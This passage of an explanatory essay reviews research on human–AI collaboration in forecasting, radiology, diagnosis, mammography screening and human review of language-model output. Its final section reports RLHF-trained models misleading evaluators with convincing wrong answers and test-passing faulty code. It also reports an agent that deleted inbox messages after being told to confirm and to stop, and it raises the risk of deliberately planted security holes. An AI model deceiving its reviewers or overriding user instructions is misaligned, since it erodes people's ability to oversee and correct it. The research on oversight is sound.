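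Weighting is also a simpler explanation for the split in the 2024 results. Suppose people always give their own view 70% of the weight and the AI's 30%, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the person's typical error is 3 and the AI's is 4, the combined squared error is 8.4, lower than the person's 9 or the AI's 16. If the person's typical error is 4 and the AI's is 3, the combined squared error is 11.2, lower than the person's 16 but higher than the AI's 9. Fixed weights can therefore produce both the gain and the loss, even if people can't tell when the AI is wrong.

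People may also misjudge how much their information overlaps with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence when it isn't, like a doctor who counts a test result that the AI has already used. In the example with errors of 3 and 4, such a person would give their own judgment a weight of 0.36. That is right if the errors are unrelated, but if their correlation is above about 0.59, the combined result is worse than the model's alone. The paper also shows that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does better than the person and the AI together.

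### A theorem about combining probabilities

Choosing the best weights requires knowing how the two sets of errors are related. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved that without this knowledge, no rule for combining two sets of probabilities is safe. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability, and rules that use only those probabilities to return a yes or no. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days they give an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they use.

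Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two parties, in any possible situation. This is a weak requirement, but the only rules that meet it always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. (If the favoured party gives a probability of exactly 50%, the rule can return either answer, but it must always be the same one.) Averaging the probabilities and following the more confident party both fail to meet the requirement.

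An invented record of 100 days shows how this can happen.

| Days | Person's chance of rain | Model's chance of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | rain |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | dry |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | dry |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | rain |

Both forecasters are calibrated. Each gives an 80% chance of rain on 75 days, and it rains on 60 of them. Each gives a 40% chance on the other 25 days, and it rains on 10. If each predicts rain whenever their stated chance is above half, each is right on 75 days. They disagree on 30 days, and it rains on none of them. On those days the average forecast is 60% and the more confident forecaster expects rain, so averaging the forecasts and following the more confident forecaster both give the wrong prediction. Either rule is right on only 60 days out of 100.

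The theorem shows that any such rule will fail somewhere, not that combining judgements usually fails. It also does not apply when more is known. Someone who had kept this record would notice that disagreement meant dry weather, and would be right on 90 days by predicting it. Combining judgements can also work when errors are independent, as in a majority vote of jurors who are each right more often than not. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that gains can be guaranteed when the two parties' errors are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be right where the other is wrong.

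The exception for certainty suggests a narrow role for a reviewer, correcting only the model's obvious errors. Brooks's Forecaster B worked in much the same way, stepping in only for the largest misses. But the guarantee holds only if the reviewer is never wrong when certain. Being right 95% of the time is not enough, because the mistakes might all be in cases where the reviewer overrides the model.

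Learning from past cases when to trust people and when to trust a model is also harder than the invented record suggests. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected people's and models' judgements on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI had lied and whether a plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%, but always choosing correctly between them would have reached 78.0%. The paper tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing, half of them with people who had seen a model's suggestions. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, chosen with hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

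### Seeing the model's answer first

The groups that answered 62.5% of the questions correctly worked without seeing a model's answer. Their errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's did with those of Google's Gemini (0.60), so the groups could add something to the models' answers. Shi and colleagues also tested people with help from a model. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

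Help from a model barely changed people's overall accuracy, which was 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on questions the model got wrong on its own, its help lowered people's accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% for Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% for Gemini. People therefore corrected Sonnet on about 7% of all questions instead of nearly 13%. With help, they did better on questions the models got right, where a reviewer has nothing to add.

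The comparison was observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search for information when working alone but not when helping people. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people were adopting the models' mistakes. It also appeared where mistakes could do real harm, with people recognising 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's.

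A reviewer who adopts some of the model's errors can look more skilful than before. For example, the person with a typical error of 4 has errors that correlate 0.5 with those of a model with a typical error of 3. If this person sees the model's answer and moves halfway towards it, their squared error falls from 16 to 9.25, still slightly worse than the model's 9, and the correlation with the model's errors rises to 0.82. If reviewers always moved exactly halfway, software could recover their original judgements, but people differ in how far they defer.

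People may do better when they can talk with a model than when they are given a finished answer. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time and the language model GPT-4o was right 71% of the time, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that it could not solve by itself. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o changed a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6%.

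They then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people working alone. Many reviewers also cannot reply to the model, because it has finished its work before they start.

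## Doctors who read scans and diagnose with AI

Radiologists often open an X-ray that an AI tool has already scored, and they can't ask the tool why it gave that score. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how radiologists use such scores. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists in the experiment, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

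### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. For each possible condition, they used a slider to rate how likely it was and said whether they would treat it or follow it up. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition.

Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert used only the image, so a radiologist with the history had information that the AI didn't. For example, a white patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely without one.

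No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists to read every case. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with an expert panel, though the results held up under several other ways of setting the standard. The main results cover two broad groups of findings: patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

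AUC, the measure for comparing the AI with the radiologists, is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided probability with the AI's reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

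When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But the distance between their probabilities and the panel's verdict did not change significantly, while access to the clinical history reduced it by 4%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

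The average stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a probability close to zero and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but it worsened the readings of those already confident that a condition was absent.

### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

Extra information can't hurt, on average, someone who uses it correctly. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The rule is simplest with odds, the chance that a patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 20% is odds of 0.25. The reader multiplies their own odds by the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely that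 AI prediction is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and two weights allow for mistakes:

log(new odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has d and b both equal to 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI, some with at least two weeks between readings. In the best-fitting model, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule would give it.

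Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely, and the AI then gives a prediction that is nine times more common in patients without the condition. The radiologist should now lower that estimate to 10%, but with a b of 0.26 lowers it only to 36%. Giving the AI's prediction too little weight wastes much of its help, but it can't explain why some readings got worse, because a radiologist who made no other mistake would always move in the right direction, just not far enough.

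The harm came from how radiologists weighed the AI's predictions. If the same shadow on an X-ray made a radiologist suspicious and raised the AI's probability, the AI's prediction partly repeated what the radiologist already knew. A careful radiologist would ask whether the prediction was higher or lower than expected for a scan that looked like this one. The radiologists behaved as if the prediction were independent evidence, and in effect compared it with how common the condition is among all patients.

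An invented case shows how this can push a radiologist the wrong way. Suppose 10% of all patients have a condition. The radiologist has noticed a shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI's prediction is 30%. Suppose also that in past cases with this pair of estimates, the condition was present 30% of the time. The radiologist should then come down to 30%. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence would go up instead. At full weight, the prediction would multiply the radiologist's odds by about 3.9, and even at a quarter of that weight it would raise the probability from 40% to about 49%.

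Agarwal and colleagues sorted the real assessments by how treating the AI as independent would change them. The error in the table is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which is coded as 0 or 1. It averaged 0.22 overall.

| Change implied by treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Effect of AI help on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −0.095 |
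| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three effects, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. The double counting also explains which predictions did harm. A prediction near zero is reassuring whether or not the radiologist allows for the overlap, so radiologists adjusted their estimates in the right direction. A middling prediction looks alarming because it is well above the usual rate, even when the radiologist should have expected a higher one from the scan. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own probabilities on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

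The model predicts the direction of these effects correctly but not their size. For the first group in the table, it predicted that AI help would reduce the error by only 0.018, about a fifth of the real reduction. The evidence that radiologists gave the AI too little weight is firmer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same tendency in a separate experiment on AI recommendations. Hurricane forecasters also seem to have given little weight to Google DeepMind's model.

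The radiologists in the experiment had little time to get used to the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists over a much longer period, as a hospital system introduced a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

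Some of those radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none, so they can't all have been using the tool well. The fall in rejections could mean that they had learned how reliable the tool was or had stopped checking carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show who was right. Patient mortality did not change, but few deaths are likely to depend on a disagreement over one scan.

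### Physicians with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) describes a late-2023 trial of GPT-4, a language model that could discuss a whole case. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources.

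Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

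The comparison with GPT-4 alone was somewhat uneven. The researchers refined the instructions they gave the model, while the physicians wrote their own without any training. Of the 50 physicians, 14 had used a language model at most once before. The model's score came from only three runs through the six cases. The grading also rewarded complete lists of evidence, which a model can produce more easily than a doctor working under a time limit.

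Goh and colleagues suggested better training in how to write instructions for the model, or tools with the instructions built in. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists other possible explanations, such as physicians sticking to their first idea or dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, but notes that the trial tested none of them. The review still treats the trial as the most rigorous test it found of whether generative AI helps physicians with complex diagnosis, but the trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

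In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the problem by setting up a version of GPT-4 to work with a doctor. Seventy physicians pasted in the same kind of case and received the model's full analysis, so they no longer had to know what to ask. One group saw the analysis before answering. The other group answered first, and the model then summarized where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, with criticism of each.

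This worked much better than just giving physicians access to the AI. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own answers scored 82%, up from 75%. On the parts that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's opinion raised the second group's score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The paper reports GPT-4's score alone as 87% in its results section and 90% in its abstract, and neither group of physicians differed significantly from GPT-4. The redesign helped physicians get closer to the model's score, but there is no sign that they improved on it.

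To get an independent second opinion, Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. They found signs in the transcripts that those answers influenced its analysis anyway. If so, a physician who took the model's agreement as confirmation would be counting their own opinion twice.

### AI alone against physicians in 2026

The 2026 comparisons used stronger models and tested AI alone against doctors. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found in April that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients and deciding on their care. The tests included real emergency department cases.

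Microsoft published a larger comparison in *Science* in October and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The benchmark turns published cases into simulated consultations. The earlier preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how a physician or an AI asks questions, orders tests and revises the possible diagnoses step by step. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates existing language models to work through these consultations.

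EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

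Much of this ability comes from the underlying language models. In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% accuracy on its own, at an estimated $7,850 in tests per case. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, reached 79.9% at $2,397 per case.

All the patients were simulated, and the physicians could not consult specialists, who would normally see cases this hard. The study also did not test physicians checking the AI's diagnoses. As EconoTimes describes it, the hospital study that Microsoft plans with Beth Israel Deaconess will not test this either, because researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

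The scores do suggest how hard such a check would be. If the physicians' errors on the hard cases were unrelated to the AI's, then in every 100 cases a physician would be right on about 6 of the 17 that the AI got wrong, but wrong on about 53 of the 83 that it got right. A reviewer who trusted their own diagnosis whenever the two differed would replace about nine correct diagnoses with wrong ones for each error they fixed. On the emergency cases, they would replace between four and five.

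If physicians and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, the balance is even worse. But checking a diagnosis may be easier than finding it. A physician might notice that the AI overlooked a test result even if they could not have named the disease themselves. Testing this directly would require a study in which physicians see the AI's answer and decide whether to change it.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

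In MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, radiologists and AI did different jobs. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, according to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to look at.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises two earlier papers from the trial, which reported 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. If every mammogram in the AI group had either one or two readings, a 44% reduction means about 12 in 100 had a second reader.

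Finding more cancers at screening does not by itself show that the method is safer, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew afterwards.

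The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, according to HealthDay (2026). ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. But with about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The trial's purpose was to show that AI-supported screening was not worse, and it succeeded. ecancer also reports that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were aggressive or advanced.

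Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 73.8% with standard double reading and significantly higher with AI support (about 80%, as the other figures imply). epocrates reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from recalling more healthy women. In each group, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm.

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
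|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more | baseline |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | 44% less | baseline |

MASAI shows that radiologists with AI could do as well as two radiologists without it, and probably better, with far less reading. It does not show how much the radiologists added to the AI, because the trial had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from that of marking suspicious areas.

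### Why dividing the work can succeed

A reviewer who corrects every output has to decide each time how far to trust the AI, allowing for the evidence they have both seen. This is difficult, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did it badly even though they knew that the AI used only the X-ray. In MASAI, the AI's score determined who should read each mammogram. No radiologist had to weigh the score against their own opinion to make that decision, so neither of the two mistakes could affect it.

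Sorting also requires less of the AI. Women with cancer must tend to get higher scores than women without it, but the AI can be wrong about any one woman, and its scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. The trial's figures imply about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, counting those found at screening and later. If the AI's 120 highest scores include 7 of the 8, about one in 17 of the mammograms the second reader looks at shows a cancer or is from a woman who will soon have one. With standard double reading, the second reader looks at all 1,000 mammograms, and the figure is one in 125. One radiologist still reads the eighth woman's mammogram, so her cancer may still be found.

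Agarwal and colleagues also used their data to calculate, for each level of the AI's prediction, whether it was best to assign a chest X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and did best without seeing its prediction. Few cases were best assigned to a radiologist with AI.

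The best split of cases between radiologists and AI depended on the cost of missing a condition. For lung patches, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed one cost less than $100. If a missed case were costly enough, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate split made fewer costly errors than having a radiologist read everything unaided, and it saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading cost. If the radiologists had correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI.

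There was a hint of this in the pooled experiments, where pairs did relatively better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But nobody in the radiology experiment worked under the calculated split. Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might behave differently if they knew the AI had handled the easy cases. They might, for instance, expect disease more often and raise more false alarms. The AI's confident mistakes would also reach patients without a radiologist seeing them, unlike in MASAI.

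Dividing cases between people and the AI in this way improves accuracy only if people do better than the AI on some identifiable group of cases. In the radiology experiment, those were the X-rays for which CheXpert gave an intermediate probability. A better model would give fewer intermediate probabilities, and if it also used the clinical history, radiologists would lose much of their advantage on the uncertain cases that remained.

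## People who check the output of language models

People check the output of language models in three main ways. Raters score a model's answers, and the developer uses the scores to train it further. Programmers review model-written code before it goes into a product. Users of AI agents (language models that can run commands, send email or spend money) approve or refuse the actions an agent proposes. A careless rating can have wider effects than a careless approval, because it goes into the training and can affect every later answer rather than a single action.

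Much now depends on this checking. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the stock-market filing described in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. From July to September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace, so people can't be reading all of it as they used to.

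The filing lists code review among Claude's tasks, so a model does some of the checking too. The filing does not define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human changes, which would help show how much the reviewers alter. People also have to check work other than code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

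### Wrong answers that convince the evaluator

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a sample of a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training rewards answers that look right to raters, including some that are wrong.

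In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the output of two small models of the time, one for reading questions and one for programming, before and after the models were trained with RLHF.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, checked the model's answers to the reading questions. They saw a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten engineering and computer science students checked the programming problems. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. They did not know which version of the model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

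Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and once with one that had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming model, so they rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They used this as a substitute for human approval because evaluators in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

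| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output after the model was trained, although its accuracy had hardly changed. In the first row, they ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

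The evaluators were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before. But training had changed the output in ways that defeated their methods. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, which helped evaluators spot its errors. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics were more convincing. Evaluators also became more likely to accept its wrong answers with complete confidence.

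Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests even more. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 27% of the full set of tests for the problem, but rejected the earlier model's program, which passed 58%.

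The training removed the visible signs of error but left most of the errors in place. The evaluators' objections became less closely related to the model's real mistakes, and the model had not improved to compensate. Statistical correction of a weather model also removes the errors that a reviewer can spot most easily, but it improves the forecast.

These percentages should not be applied to current models, which are far more capable, or to reviewers who have a whole afternoon. The programming reward was also deliberately crude. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. Developers can do that when a problem has a full set of tests, but not for a long essay or advice, where human opinion may be the only signal. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check answers can be fooled in the same way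 the evaluators were.

### Model-written critiques

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried giving the reviewer a second model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments pointing out errors in code. To score the comments they needed code with known faults, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder for the models to find.

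OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool it used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

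On code with naturally occurring model errors, raters preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time, even though people had an advantage because the set contained only bugs that a human rater had already noticed. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to shorter reviews and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They add that some people could surely outperform the models, but this is little reassurance for an operator who employs ordinary reviewers.

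In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, reword or add to them. They often kept comments as they were or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their critiques were much more thorough than those of people working alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, but they contained fewer trivial complaints and fewer nonexistent bugs.

Software can also reduce false alarms by producing shorter critiques, but it then misses more bugs. McAleese and colleagues tried several lengths and found that the teams balanced thoroughness and false alarms better than CriticGPT alone did at any of them. The reviewers added value to the best automatic output by recognising when the critic was wrong about a bug, which is easier than finding a bug that the critic has missed.

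The test used short pieces of code, so nobody had to follow a fault across several files. Shi and colleagues later found that, on other tasks, help from a model made people worse on the questions the model got wrong, and the test doesn't rule out the same problem here. If a critic misses a bug and its comments look complete, a reviewer may stop looking.

### Approving an agent's actions

Approval prompts require a much quicker decision than code review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A prompt protects the user only if separate software blocks the action until someone answers.

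Yan tested what people do when the software holds actions back. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for instance by reading private information the tasks didn't require. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model reviewed each action automatically. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

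People who approved every action let through about 40% of excessive actions, and automatic review let through about 46%. The difference could be chance, so it is unclear whether human approval gave better protection than the model did. In the third group, where participants set rules, 60% of excessive actions went ahead. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that took place. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time when Yan included the time spent setting them.

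Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, because a person can welcome an action they didn't request, and the simulation put no real money or email at risk. Even so, the participants had only 18 decisions to make, and many agents in real use ask for approval far more often.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. Because the reports all describe failures, they can't show how often a prompt prevents damage.

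A reviewer may also have to notice a pattern across several actions. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder and later make the folder public, when either action would be acceptable by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screen designs for such cases. The conventional design leaves out the details of the action, the relevant policy and the agent's earlier actions. A reviewer with only that screen would have to remember the copied list to see anything wrong with making the folder public.

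### When the model is as good as the reviewer

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, on its coding and optimisation tasks. The best public models succeed about half the time on new tasks that have checkable answers and take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

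This makes redoing a model's work a much less useful way to check it. If their answers differ, a reviewer who is wrong as often as the model learns only that one of them has made a mistake, and finding that out could take more than three working days. Reviewers therefore have to rely on checks that are easier than the task, such as running tests, confirming a quoted figure or looking for familiar faults. The students in Wen and colleagues' study worked this way, and the trained model's errors were the kind that simple tests miss.

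A capable model can still leave a reviewer plenty of errors to find. At the 27-hour limit, about half the attempts fail. But if software can test the answers, it can catch many of these failures without a reviewer. The fair baseline for a human reviewer is then the output that has already passed the tests, because a programmer who rejects code that would have failed an automatic test adds nothing.

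People keep more of an advantage on tasks where software cannot check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that reinforcement learning works best when software can check the result, which is why it has helped so much with code and mathematics.

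Reviewers are most likely to add value on work that is hard to score. To find out whether they do, an operator will have to rely on other people's opinions, because there is no objective measurement to check the reviewers' judgments against.

### Where the weather comparison holds and fails

The arithmetic of editing applies to language models as well as weather models, and the choice of baseline matters just as much. The contractors' reviews looked weak compared with CriticGPT's, just as local forecasters' small corrections looked weak compared with an average of several models.

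The main practical difference between weather forecasters and people who check language models is that forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Forecasters in Australia's Northern Territory largely stopped making harmful temperature edits after they saw their scores. A programmer who approves faulty code may not find out for months, if ever, and may not learn that a rejected change was sound. Wen and colleagues could measure errors only because other people had already settled the correct answers without a time limit or written dozens of tests for each program.

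A second reviewer is an imperfect check on the first, because both may overlook the same things. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, they showed a contractor the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without a critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of them. Part of the difference arises because the contractors saw only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some may have given in to a persuasive critique. The result is still a reason not to treat agreement between two people as proof that an answer is good.

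Weather models also aren't adjusted to please forecasters. If forecasters learn that a model runs too warm in one valley, they can allow for the error until somebody fixes it. But developers who train a language model on reviewers' judgements may remove the faults that reviewers notice and leave those that reviewers miss. Reviewers' experience then becomes less useful with each round of training, even if nobody intends the model to deceive them.

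The strongest reason to keep a reviewer despite poor average scores is that the job may be to prevent rare disasters. An agent might delete a company's records, or a model might deliberately put a security hole in a program. Average accuracy barely registers such events. A simple calculation shows when review is worth its cost:

p × c × L > (1 − p) × f × B + t

Here p is the share of actions that would do serious harm, c is the share of those that the reviewer stops, and L is the loss from each one that goes ahead. For harmless actions, f is the share that the reviewer blocks and B is the loss from each block. The value of the reviewer's time per action is t.

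Suppose that one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful and that the reviewer stops 60% of those, roughly the rate at which Yan's participants stopped excessive actions when each action needed their approval. Suppose also that the reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, at a cost of $5 each, and that each check costs 50 cents. In 10,000 actions the reviewer blocks about 100 harmless ones, so the share of correct decisions falls from 99.99% to about 99%. Review is still worth paying for if a harmful action would cost more than about $9,200. Many would cost far more, so a reviewer can be worth paying for even while lowering average accuracy.

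But this argument depends on c, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only 5% of them, the loss has to exceed $110,000 before review is worth its cost, and if the reviewer catches none, no loss is large enough. Poor review can also increase the danger, because an operator who believes that someone will stop a harmful action may give an agent access to more systems.

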